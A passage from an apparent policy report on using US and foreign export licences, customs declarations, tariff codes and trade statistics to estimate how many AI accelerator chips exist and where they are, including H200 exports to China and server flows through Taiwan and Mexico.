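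The second item is unusual because the licensing system normally has no record of US installations. Here, a seller must report a domestic total in order to sell abroad. BIS needs this total because exports of a model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the US. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this cap could allow between 787,000 and one million H200s, which implies US shipments of about 1.6 to 2 million, though BIS would have the seller's own figure in the file.

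Before each shipment, an independent US laboratory must confirm that the chips match their declared performance. The lab may test a representative sample that it chooses itself. Its certificate is good evidence that a batch existed and was in the United States on a given date. It does not identify every chip in the batch, and none of the required certifications has to include serial numbers.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes that it will refuse applications to send the same chips to China from another country. An H200 packaged in Taiwan must therefore fly to the United States and pass the lab test before it is exported to China. This detour makes these chips easier to trace than most, because it adds a US import entry and a US export declaration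 to the licence file.

BIS expected the change to bring only about 100 more applications a year. If sellers used the whole allowance within a year, the average application would cover roughly 8,000 to 10,000 chips. Reading so few files would be quick, but each would describe a whole order without showing how the recipient later divided it among its sites.

### How many chips leave no licence file

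Most AI chips have never needed a US export licence, because most of them are in the United States. The Institute for Progress puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75%. If the US share of chips is the same, about 15 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate are in the US. The true US number is probably somewhat lower, since American operators tend to have newer and faster chips.

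Much of the remaining 25% went unlicensed as well. Chips for most of Europe, Japan and South Korea needed no licence unless the buyer had a parent in an embargoed country, and neither did chips for Malaysia and Singapore before November 2026. Huawei's accelerators were never the subject of a US export licence, and smuggled chips have no genuine one for their final destination. If half of the foreign stock lacks a file, the share without one comes to 87.5% of the world total:

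75% + (25% ÷ 2) = 87.5%

No published source gives the licensed share of the foreign stock, so the figure of one half is a guess. The total would fall below 80% only if the licensed share were implausibly high.

Licence exceptions leave slightly more shipments without a licence file, because they let an exporter ship a controlled item without applying if the sale meets set conditions. Morrison Foerster note that the November rule removed several exceptions but kept Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which allows companies to move chips between factories and warehouses outside the embargoed countries. Exporters must keep evidence that they met the conditions, so an investigator would have to ask them for it.

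Licence files cover only a small share of the world's AI chips, so they are a poor starting point for a global count. They are still useful because they are concentrated on the countries where a hidden cluster would worry the United States most, and because a licence application is one of the few records in which a buyer has to state what the chips are for.

### The export declaration

Export declarations cover many exports that don't need a licence. An exporter generally has to file one when the goods under one tariff code in a shipment are worth more than $2,500, or at any value when the goods need a licence. A single H100 costs far more than $2,500. The main exception is goods shipped to Canada for use there, which need no declaration unless they need a licence, because the United States takes its figures for exports to Canada from Canadian import records.

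The exporter or its freight forwarder files the data in the Automated Export System before the goods leave. When the system accepts the filing, it issues an Internal Transaction Number, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as proof of filing. The number does not prove that the goods left, because a flight can be cancelled or a customer can withdraw after the filing. The exporter then has to correct or delete the entry.

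The country of ultimate destination field has a similar limit, because the exporter enters the final destination it knows of at the time of export. If a Dutch distributor has not yet found a customer, the exporter may honestly enter the Netherlands for chips that end up in Poland. The consignee type can help identify such cases, since an entry marked "reseller" is likely to need another step of tracing.

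Avellar and Grunewald give commercial and national-security reasons for letting only BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service see export declarations, including that a rival could use them to learn a company's customers, volumes and prices. Section 301(g) of Title 13 of the US Code exempts the declarations from public disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. The public sees only the trade totals that the Census Bureau compiles from them.

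An exporter can retrieve its own filings, but even a willing exporter can't pass on the official record for "nonofficial purposes" under the Foreign Trade Regulations. It could still give an auditor the invoice and waybill behind the filing. A treaty inspector would probably need US government authorisation to see the declarations themselves. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a secure platform through which BIS could share the relevant data with accredited auditors.

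### Chips that go straight from Taiwan

A chip shipped from Taiwan to a third country produces no US export declaration, even if an American company designed it or sent the invoice from California. Declarations are required only for goods that leave the United States.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims licensing authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology. The November 2026 rule kept this provision's worldwide scope for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster. A shipment from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur can therefore need a US licence without appearing in any US shipment data.

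| Shipment since 19 November 2026 | US licence file | US export declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to a data centre in Virginia | No | No, but a US import entry |
| Texas to a German company in Germany | No | Yes |
| Taiwan to a German company in Germany | No | No |
| Taiwan to a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | No |
| Taiwan to a US cloud company's site in Malaysia | No, but a report to BIS | No |
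| H200s from Taiwan through a US lab to China | Yes | Yes |

The third row is the most serious problem for a baseline, because a large legal purchase by a European company can leave no record with the US government. Most assembly takes place in Asia, so many deliveries to customers outside the United States probably fall in this row. The customs service in Taiwan, or in whichever country the server was assembled, holds the equivalent declaration.

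In the case shown in the fourth row, BIS knows what it allowed to be exported but does not automatically receive a record of what was shipped. It can obtain one by making shipment reports a condition of the licence.

### From permission to proof of delivery

Permission to export a chip can be a poor guide to how many are shipped, as sales of the H200 to China show. By January 2026, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million, well above the Institute for Progress's upper estimate of one million for the US cap. NVIDIA had about 700,000 in stock and had made roughly 250,000 more by early March, but none of these figures is a count of H200s in Chinese data centres. NVIDIA then reportedly halted production because Beijing had not approved the imports. In mid-March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a restart after Chinese regulators had given approval.

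Suppose BIS licenses the export of 5,000 accelerators to a company in Riyadh, and the export declarations citing that licence add up to 3,000. The declarations are better evidence of what was shipped than the licence is, because each describes a particular shipment. A Saudi import entry can confirm that the 3,000 reached the country, but the data centre's receiving report is needed to show that they reached the site. The other 2,000 may still be on order, or the buyer may have cancelled them, and the licence file will look the same in either case.

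Officials can also inspect the equipment in person, but they can be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro. According to the charges, the men had already sent the real servers to China illegally and set up non-working replicas for the inspectors, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the representatives' credentials against names submitted in advance and physically test whether the equipment works. If the allegations are true, the export records and the visible serial numbers could have matched while the chips were in another country.

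### Fuller reports from data centres and chip factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has experimented with a record much closer to an inventory. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) programme, which let a foreign data centre that passed a review receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each sale. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, as they stood in August 2026, required a track record or credible plan on physical, cyber and personnel security and on compliance with US export law.

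In exchange, the operator had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months. Unlike a licence file or an export declaration, these reports cover the site where the chips are installed and can show how many have left since the previous report.

Few operators, if any, are publicly known to have received the authorisation, and the programme may already have ended. According to Gayed, the November 2026 rule deleted the programme's framework from the regulations. If so, the United States dropped the reporting duty most useful for establishing a baseline just as it extended licensing to five more countries. Avellar and Grunewald had instead proposed extending the inventory duty beyond approved data centres.

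Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators”*, foundries such as TSMC must also report to BIS the advanced chips they make for certain designers. In principle, these reports could give the government a production total to compare with all later records. But they need not cover authorised designers that are also on BIS's approved list. That list includes NVIDIA, AMD and Google's parent company, so the reports leave out most of the world's stock of AI accelerators. The omission makes sense because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) introduced the reports to watch newer customers that might divert chips.

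An older rule already requires finer detail for some exports. Under section 743.2 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules on special reports, exporters that ship certain high-performance computers to a list of higher-risk countries must afterwards file reports that include model and serial numbers. The rule covers AI servers only incidentally, because it measures computers by their speed on the 64-bit numbers used in scientific computing, and it does not cover servers shipped from Asia. A short new regulation could apply the same reporting format to accelerators.

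### Who can read the files, and for how long

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts licence applications and related information from freedom-of-information requests, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Congressional committees responsible for export controls can request the information but normally may not publish it.

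Since August 2025, the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act has required the Commerce Department to report every year to the responsible House and Senate committees, with the first report due by August 2026. For each application it covers, the report gives the applicant, the item, its estimated value, the end user and the decision. It also includes the results of end-use checks.

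For AI chips, the report covers only buyers that have ties to embargoed countries and are also on BIS's Entity List or its list of military end users. A Chinese cloud company on neither list could receive 50,000 licensed H200s without appearing in the report. Legislators would therefore learn more about sales to the most suspect companies than about the total number of chips licensed for China.

Section 762.6 requires exporters to keep their copies for at least five years, compared with ten under US sanctions law since the Treasury Department extended its own retention period in March 2025. Once BIS or another agency asks a company for a record, even informally, section 762.6 also bars the company from destroying it without that agency's written permission. A government preparing a baseline could use this provision at once by writing to the main chipmakers, server builders and distributors.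 The letter could preserve the early H100 files before they begin to expire in late 2027. It would not recover records that companies have already discarded, and it would be hard to enforce against a small reseller abroad.

### Permit files in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia

Taiwan's files may be the most valuable outside the United States because so many accelerators are first shipped from there. Exporters need a permit for goods on Taiwan's list of strategic high-tech commodities, and the application identifies the buyer, the end user and the intended use. The list largely follows the European Union's, so a chip that the United States controls is not automatically on it. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted entities, so more sales to them required permits. Customs declarations cover a far larger share of exports than permits do.

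Getting access to either record in Taiwan would raise a diplomatic problem, because Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations and probably could not join a treaty on AI chips in the usual way. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that also involves the United States. A similar arrangement could give treaty inspectors access to Taiwanese export data, though China might object.

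Singapore requires permits for strategic goods under its Strategic Goods (Control) Act, including some goods that only pass through its port. Traders must keep the supporting documents for five years. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly making false statements to suppliers about who would receive servers that may have contained NVIDIA chips. The servers went on to Malaysia. The case suggests how diversion can get past a permit system, since a permit file based on the same statements would have contained the same error.

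Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone who exports, transships or transits high-performance AI chips of US origin to obtain a strategic trade permit and notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. These permits record departures, so in a baseline they would mainly be used to subtract chips from Malaysia's total. Chips that left before the requirement took effect will usually have only a customs entry, and chips smuggled out may have no Malaysian record.

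## How tariff codes classify AI accelerators

A chip that crosses a border without a licence or permit normally still has a customs entry, which describes the goods mainly by tariff code. The code determines the duty and the category in which the goods appear in trade statistics. No tariff code is reserved for AI accelerators. Customs services classify an accelerator by its physical form at the border, so the same chip can change code more than once between the factory and the data centre.

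### How a code is built

The first six digits of a tariff code come from the Harmonized System, a list that the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains and nearly all trading countries use. Each country can then add digits of its own. US import codes have ten, as in the code for a bare graphics processor:

| Part of the code | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | Electrical machinery and equipment | Harmonized System |
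| 8542 | Electronic integrated circuits | Harmonized System |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Harmonized System |
| 8542.31.00 | No further division for duty purposes | United States |
| 8542.31.0040 | Graphics processing units (GPUs) | United States, for statistics only |

The last two digits are the statistical suffix. USITC's *Electrical Machinery and Equipment and Parts Thereof*, the chapter of the US tariff that covers chips, has separate suffixes for GPUs, central processing units (CPUs, the general-purpose chips that run a computer), digital signal processors and other processors.

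Other countries need not have a GPU category. An analyst comparing two countries' figures can rely only on the first six digits of a code, and 8542.31 also covers the controllers in cars and washing machines. US import and export codes for the same product can also differ after the sixth digit, because exporters may use a separate list called Schedule B. A computer circuit board that enters the United States under 8473.30.1180 can leave under 8473.30.0002.

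### From bare processor to server

An accelerator first falls under 8542.31, which covers processors "whether or not combined with memories", so packaging the processor with its high-bandwidth memory doesn't change the code. Memory stacks that cross a border by themselves belong under 8542.32, the subheading for memory chips. Google's TPU is not a GPU, so a bare TPU entering the United States would probably go under the suffix for other processors, and a search for the GPU suffix would miss it.

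Once a manufacturer mounts the processor on a circuit board, customs no longer treats it as an integrated circuit. Customs usually classifies the board as a computer part under 8473.30, but might classify it as a computer "unit" under 8471.80. A unit must connect to the computer's CPU and exchange data with it in a form the system can use. An accelerator card arguably does both, so the boundary between the two codes is unclear. The US semiconductor tariff of January 2026 lists both, which suggests that the government expects accelerators under either.

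Once a server builder combines the board with a CPU, the result is classified as a processing unit under 8471.50, whether it is a single server or a full rack.

### The mining-card decision

A dispute about cryptocurrency mining produced the most useful decision on accelerator boards. In October and November 2021, the mining company Atlas Power imported NVIDIA CMP 170HX boards from China. Each board has 8 gigabytes of memory, no display output, and a GA100 processor, the design NVIDIA also used in its A100 data-centre accelerator.

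Customs originally accepted the code 8473.30.1180, for circuit boards that are computer parts, other than memory modules. When Atlas sued over the duty, the government argued for 8543.90.68 instead, a catch-all code for parts of electrical machines that have no category of their own. Wang (2026), in *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, a decision of the US Court of International Trade, rejected that argument in three steps:

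1. The board is a part or accessory, because it cannot compute anything without a machine that has a CPU.
2. That machine is a computer. The government said that Atlas's servers could only mine cryptocurrency, but its own expert acknowledged that Atlas could install a different operating system.
3. The board's principal use is with computers, since it has no use when disconnected from one.

The same reasoning should apply to an H100 card, which also needs a host CPU and runs in a programmable server. The judge considered other classifications and found no alternative to the two the parties had argued. This favours 8473.30 over 8471.80 for such boards, although the judge did not discuss 8471.80 by name.

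Atlas won on the tariff code but did not get the exclusions it wanted from a 25% duty on Chinese goods. Two of those exclusions covered boards that render images or improve a computer's graphics. Wang found that the mining boards could do neither, because NVIDIA had deliberately disabled their graphics functions. The ordinary code therefore covers both graphics cards and pure computing boards, and only the exclusions separated them. The exclusions applied only to goods from China, so they would not help an investigator find accelerators made in Taiwan.

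The parties also used "GPU" for both the processor and the whole board, so the judge had to specify which she meant. Commercial paperwork can contain the same ambiguity. An invoice for 100 GPUs could describe bare processors under 8542.31 or finished boards under 8473.30.

### The GB300 rack ruling

Importers can ask US customs for a ruling before they ship a product. In March 2026 the agency answered a request made for Pegatron, a contract manufacturer, about NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) describes a rack of 18 compute trays, each with two CPUs and four GPUs. That makes 72 GPUs in all:

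18 × 4 = 72

The trays arrive in Mexico from Taiwan already assembled. Workers there install them in a rack, add cooling, power and network equipment, test the rack and ship it to the United States. Customs classified the finished rack under 8471.50.0150. It also noted that each tray falls under 8471.50 when it enters Mexico. The first six digits of the code therefore stay the same while the number of accelerators in one item rises from four to 72.

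The agency treated the rack as a product of Taiwan for the purpose of extra duties, because the trays do the essential processing and the work in Mexico does not turn them into a different product. Yet the same rack qualified for preferential treatment under the North American trade agreement. A record may therefore give a country of origin as well as billing, shipping, headquarters and installation locations, and that country can be one the rack has never been in.

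A ruling applies only to the product that the importer described, and customs may later check whether the description was accurate. Other importers can use the GB300 ruling as guidance, but some AI racks may have entered under different codes.

### Other goods and units of quantity

None of the three main codes covers only AI hardware. In July 2026, US customs classified a small motherboard for gaming and AI computers under the same ten-digit code as the GB300 rack. The ruling, *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2026), describes a board with 32 gigabytes of memory and one AMD chip that combines a CPU and a GPU. Other rulings listed under the code concern gaming PCs and single-board computers.

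The two board decisions also suggest that adding a CPU can change a circuit board's code. The mining board, which had no CPU, was classified as a computer part, while the AMD board, which had one, was classified as a processing unit. NVIDIA's newer boards, which combine its Grace CPU with GPUs, may therefore belong under 8471.50 even before anyone installs them in a server. An investigator who searched only 8473.30 could miss these boards.

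Customs entries usually include a quantity, but it counts items as they were shipped. The USITC chapter gives the unit for bare processors as "No.", or number of items. Customs services normally count complete machines under 8471.50 the same way, but some, including China's, record parts under 8473.30 by weight. Weight helps in counting accelerators only if the model is known.

Suppose a hypothetical batch of 72 accelerators crosses a border at every stage of assembly, and each customs service counts by number:

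| Form at the border | US code | Items recorded | Some other goods under the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare processors | 8542.31.0040 | 72 | Processors for gaming cards |
| Boards with one accelerator each | 8473.30.1180 | 72 | Graphics cards, mining boards |
| Trays with four accelerators each | 8471.50.0150 | 18 | Gaming PCs, some motherboards |
| One full rack | 8471.50.0150 | 1 | The same as for trays |

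Adding up the four entries would give 163 items for 72 accelerators. Item counts can also be too low, since an entry for 1,000 items under 8471.50.0150 could mean 1,000 racks containing 72,000 data-centre accelerators. It could also mean 1,000 motherboards with none. Price can help distinguish the two shipments, but the code and quantity would be the same for both.

The choice among these codes also involves little money, because the ordinary US duty is zero for all three forms. Importers and customs officers have more reason to examine a classification when an extra duty depends on it, as in the Atlas case.

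### Codes that depend on chip speed

In January 2026 the United States created import codes that depend partly on chip performance. President Trump imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips, effective 15 January, under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows import restrictions for national-security reasons. The terms appear in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

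The duty covers only goods under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. The product must also be or contain a chip that fits one of two performance windows:

| | Total processing performance (TPP) | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| First window | More than 14,000 and less than 17,500 | More than 4,500 and less than 5,000 gigabytes per second |
| Second window | More than 20,800 and less than 21,100 | More than 5,800 and less than 6,200 gigabytes per second |

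TPP is the same measure as in the export rules, but the tariff writes it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Datasheets count each step as two operations, so TPP equals the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. The H100 and H200 both have a TPP of 15,824.

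If a chip has different TPP values at different bit lengths, the highest one applies. Importers must use the speed for ordinary calculations, not the higher figure that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

With datasheet speeds on 16-bit numbers, the calculations for AMD's MI325X and NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, are:

MI325X: 1,307.4 × 16 ≈ 20,918

B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Result |
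|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (server module) | 15,824 | 3,350 | Outside: bandwidth too low |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | First window |
| AMD MI300X | 20,918 | 5,300 | Outside: bandwidth too low |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Second window |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | Outside: both values too high |

The windows are narrow enough to separate the H200 from the H100, which uses the same processor, and no ordinary tariff code can do that. But the windows exclude Blackwell, which is faster than any chip in either one. These codes are therefore useful for finding two particular models but of little use for counting accelerators in general.

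The test applies to the chip inside a product, so a server with eight H200s is covered even though its combined performance is far above the window. A bare H200 processor is not covered, because its code, 8542.31, is not among the three listed. If a company imported bare processors and mounted them on boards in the United States, its entries would not show the special codes.

### What the exemption codes record

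Most uses in the United States are exempt from the duty. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) gives importers nine codes to report alongside the ordinary one. Code 9903.79.01 means that the chip fits a window and the importer owes 25%. Code 9903.79.02 means that the goods fall under one of the three ordinary codes but fit neither window, so it covers both Blackwell racks and gaming PCs. The other seven are for chips that fit a window but have an exempt use:

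| Code | Declared use in the United States |
|---|---|
| 9903.79.03 | Data centres |
| 9903.79.04 | Repairs or replacements |
| 9903.79.05 | Research and development |
| 9903.79.06 | Startups |
| 9903.79.07 | Consumer electronics outside data centres, including gaming and workstations |
| 9903.79.08 | Civil industry outside data centres, such as factory robotics |
| 9903.79.09 | The public sector |

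These codes are unusual among customs data because they record something about where the chips will go next. The data-centre code is the most informative of them. It applies only to a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data. If each H200 and its share of the server and cooling use about 1.4 kilowatts, 100 megawatts is enough for roughly 71,000 of them:

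100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 ≈ 71,000

An investigator could reasonably look for chips entered under this code at the few very large US sites. But the code does not identify the site, and a single shipment may contain only a small part of the chips the site will hold.

Smaller data centres don't qualify for 9903.79.03, but their chips may qualify for another exemption. The startup code applies to an "emerging growth company", a term from securities law that can include companies with annual revenue of more than $1 billion. Research and development is also defined broadly. A young company doing research in a 150-megawatt data centre could apparently choose among three codes, so a low total under 9903.79.03 would not prove that few chips went to data centres.

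Entries under code 9903.79.01 probably include many of the chips bound for China, along with chips for smaller US data centres that have no exemption. Export rules require H200s from Taiwan to enter the United States for testing before a seller can export them to China, and none of the seven exempt uses covers chips imported for re-export. The proclamation also rules out the usual refund of duty on re-exported goods.

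The import entries may not include every chip that was tested in the United States and then exported. The duty applies when goods are "entered for consumption", the formal step that releases them into the US market. Chips that stayed in a bonded warehouse or a foreign trade zone (an area where companies can hold goods without completing that step) might be tested and exported without being entered this way. An investigator would have to compare the import entries with the laboratories' certificates and the export declarations.

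The importer reports the special code, the ordinary code, and the value on the same entry line. U.S. Customs and Border Protection usually requires importers to attach the value to the ordinary code. Because both codes are on one line, a customs official who can see individual lines could match H200-class servers to their declared use, but someone with only separate totals for each code could not.

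The terms of the duty may change while the tariff code stays the same. The Commerce Secretary had to report on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July 2026 so that the president could decide whether to modify the duty, and the proclamation also raised the possibility of much broader semiconductor tariffs. If the government widened the range of specifications the duty covers, new models would appear under the existing code, 9903.79.01. Analysts should therefore read each entry with the version of the tariff in force on its date.

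### Splits, deletions and the 2028 revision

A government committee revises US statistical suffixes twice a year. USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* lists the changes for January and February 2026, and its July edition lists the next set. Neither set added a separate category for AI hardware under headings 8471, 8473 or 8542.

The committee could create a separate code without waiting for an international agreement. In July it gave certified organic Brussels sprouts and hydrogen-powered fork-lift trucks their own codes. It also split one code for inverters, which convert electrical current, into six according to capacity. A similar split of 8471.50.0150 could separate servers with data-centre accelerators from gaming PCs. The committee could also add a second unit of quantity to record the number of accelerators inside, as it did in February when it added weight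 as a second unit for transformers.

Such a split would help only with later shipments. After the committee divided a code for high-frequency transistors in February, analysts could continue the old series by adding the two new codes together, but they could not divide the old figures between the new codes. Merging codes removes detail from later entries. In the same month, the committee combined three codes for grinding machines into one, so entries since then do not show which of the three types a machine is.

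USITC publishes a history that links each deleted code to its replacements, so an analyst who knows the date of an old entry can still use it. The tariff changes more than twice a year. The July 2026 suffix changes came in the eleventh numbered revision of that year's schedule (USITC, *2026 HTS Revision 11*, 2026).

The international digits change much less often. According to Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the Harmonized System and the upcoming HS 2028 changes*, countries normally review them every five years, but the latest cycle took six because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The new edition takes effect on 1 January 2028. WCO's *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026) reports 428 new six-digit subheadings and 172 deleted ones, bringing the total to 5,852 subheadings.

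Thomson Reuters highlights changes including medical supplies for emergencies and a new structure for vaccines. For a chip baseline, it matters whether any new subheading separates accelerators or AI servers from the other goods under 8471, 8473 and 8542. The split would have to be in the first six digits to give all countries the same category, because a new US suffix would improve only US records.

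WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* promises correlation tables that match the old subheadings to the new ones. Analysts will need them to track any affected goods from one edition to the next. The tables cannot add detail missing from the original entries, so a server that crossed a border in 2026 will still be recorded under the same code as gaming PCs.

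## What trade statistics and shipment-level customs data show

Statistical offices add up customs entries by tariff code, partner country and month, and publish the totals. These trade statistics are mostly free and cover nearly every legal cross-border shipment, whether or not it needed a licence. They give the value of the goods and often a quantity, but no company names or chip models. The individual entries contain more detail. Some countries release them, and commercial firms sell copies.

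### The main flows

Taiwan publishes its trade figures within about ten days of the end of each month. Its exports to the United States reached a record $32.93 billion in October 2026, up 55.9% from a year earlier, according to *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (何, 2026). Exports to ASEAN countries were $18.46 billion, slightly below the record $18.88 billion that *台灣出口又噴了！9月衝上872億美元、年增逾6成 進出口、出超「三創高」* (黃, 2026) reported for September. Servers and graphics cards were among the goods behind Taiwan's export growth in September.

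Detailed US trade figures take about five weeks to appear. *July 2026 Press Highlights* (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) lists record imports from Mexico ($60.5 billion), Vietnam ($26.4 billion), Taiwan ($25.7 billion) and Thailand ($14.0 billion). Total US goods imports then rose to a record $365 billion in October. *Trump, the trade deficit and AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) links that rise to the country's AI build-out.

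All these totals include every kind of product. The public usually gets figures for servers alone from banks and data companies. S&P Global's *Picture This* (2026) gives a widely repeated figure of $28.4 billion for Mexico's imports of computer servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, compared with $15.1 billion in all of 2025. In Mexico News Daily, *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* gives estimates by the bank Banamex for US purchases from Mexico and Taiwan, and *Mexico in Numbers* gives the Bank of Mexico's total for imports from Taiwan.

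| Flow | All goods | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to the US | $32.9 billion, October 2026 | $72.2 billion, first half of 2026 |
| Taiwan to Mexico | $43.9 billion, first half of 2026 | $28.4 billion, first half of 2026 |
| Mexico to the US | $60.5 billion, July 2026 | $60.4 billion, first half of 2026 |
| Taiwan to Southeast Asia | $18.5 billion, October 2026 | No total in the monthly headlines |

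Taiwan's exports to Southeast Asia are the hardest to interpret. Malaysia packages and tests chips for much of the world, so some of what Taiwan sends there is unfinished processors that will soon be re-exported. The same total includes servers for Malaysian data centres. TrendForce's *Taiwan’s Exports to Mexico Soar 480% in January* (2025) put Taiwan's exports to ASEAN at $8.28 billion in January 2025 and reported that exports of computer and audiovisual products had grown by 120%, with the largest increase in sales to Malaysia. Monthly exports to ASEAN have more than doubled since then, but only a breakdown by country and tariff code would show how much of the growth was in servers.

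### What counts as a server

Reported totals for US server imports are $37 billion in 2023 and $165 billion in 2025, but neither is much use without knowing which tariff codes it covers. One way to check is to compare them with *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, in which Federal Reserve economists De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) define AI-related trade as the three codes that cover most accelerator boards and servers (8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30). The monthly figures in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026) add up to US imports under these codes of $73.9 billion in 2023 and $127.6 billion in 2024.

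The $37 billion is almost exactly half of the 2023 total. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, puts server imports at $61.76 billion in 2024, or 48% of that year's total. The similar shares suggest that both figures cover only 8471.50, the code for processing units, and exclude boards imported separately.

The 2025 figure also looks about right, though it does not quite match other estimates. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives server exports of $86 billion for Taiwan and $80 billion for Mexico. If both figures refer to sales to the United States, as the context suggests, their sum of $166 billion is slightly more than the reported total from all countries.

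A broader definition changes the result far more than such discrepancies do. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, from the Coalition for Prosperous America, counts nearly $580 billion of imports in 2025 as the "computing stack" of data centres, which includes semiconductors as well as servers. That is three and a half times the figure for servers in the same country and year. The coalition campaigns for domestic manufacturing and has a reason to prefer a large number, but the wider definition isn't wrong, because it measures more than server imports.

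Using the customs code for bare graphics processors would undercount GPU imports. De Soyres and colleagues note that US imports under this code are far below what TSMC's production for NVIDIA would imply, probably because most GPUs arrive inside boards or servers. CSIS estimates that about 80% of all chips the United States imports enter inside other goods.

### One rack in two countries' exports

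Adding up national export figures counts some chips twice. Suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan exports 18 compute trays, with 72 GPUs in all, to a factory in Mexico at a declared value of $3.0 million. Workers there build the trays into a rack and export it to Texas at a declared value of $3.5 million. These values are invented, but Instrumental's *AI Data Centers Paid $6B+ In Tariffs In 2025* gives a similar price of $3 million to $4 million for a top AI rack.

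| Record | Value | GPUs inside |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports to Mexico | $3.0 million | 72 |
| Mexico's exports to the US | $3.5 million | 72 |
| Sum of the two | $6.5 million | 144 |
| What arrived in Texas | $3.5 million | 72 |

National totals can also count the same hardware twice. S&P Global puts Mexico's server exports at $82.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Adding the $28.4 billion of servers that Mexico bought from Taiwan gives $111.3 billion, but this double-counts the many Taiwanese servers that Mexico then exported. World totals have the same problem. De Soyres and colleagues report more than $272 billion of AI-related trade in the first half of 2025, including about $17.3 billion of imports by Mexico. Much of that imported hardware would have been counted again when Mexico exported it north.

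Using only US imports avoids double counting in an estimate of what reached the United States. For a world count, the usual remedy is to subtract the assembling country's imports from its exports. Subtracting $28.4 billion in imports from Mexico's exports would still leave many chips counted twice, because components also enter Mexico as boards and parts. TrendForce reported that graphics cards were the main product in the $2.7 billion of goods Taiwan sent to Mexico in January 2025.

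The scale of Mexico's other imports suggests how much the subtraction would miss. Mexico News Daily cites an estimate by the bank UBS that more than 95% of the inputs in Mexican-made computers and electronics come from abroad. If that share applies to the value of the servers, Mexico needed about $79 billion of imported components for six months of server exports:

$82.9 billion × 0.95 ≈ $78.8 billion

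Yet Mexico's total imports from Taiwan in those months, including goods unrelated to servers, came to only $43.9 billion. Some of the remaining $35 billion may reflect price increases between import and export, or components that arrived in 2025. The rest must have come from other countries, and part of it could be accelerators already counted in those countries' exports.

### Origin, consignment and destination

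Trade statistics can link a shipment to three different countries. The country of origin is where the goods were made, under legal tests of how much each factory changed them. The country of consignment is where the seller sent them from. The country of final destination is the last country the exporter knew they were going to when they left. Import statistics normally use origin and export statistics use destination, so the importing and exporting countries may not list each other as trading partners for the same sale.

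For the rack in the example, the records could look like this:

| Record | Partner country it names | What that country means |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese export | Mexico, or the US if the exporter knows where the rack will go | Destination |
| Mexican import | Taiwan | Origin |
| Mexican export | United States | Destination |
| US import | Taiwan or Mexico | Origin |
| US import, separate field | Mexico | Country of export |

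The GB300 ruling assigned one country of origin for extra duties and another under the regional trade agreement, so the US record could show either. US import statistics list goods by origin. A rack trucked across the border at Ciudad Juárez may therefore be counted as an import from Taiwan, even though Taiwan recorded the trays as an export to Mexico.

Such racks could help explain a large discrepancy in the 2026 figures. According to S&P Global, 93.9% of Mexico's server exports went to the United States over the year to June. Applying that share to Mexico's server exports for the half-year gives about $77.8 billion, but Banamex puts US purchases from Mexico at only $60.4 billion. The two figures would be compatible if US statistics attributed some of the difference to Taiwan. The figures may also use different tariff codes, since neither S&P Global nor Mexico News Daily gives the codes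 behind its number.

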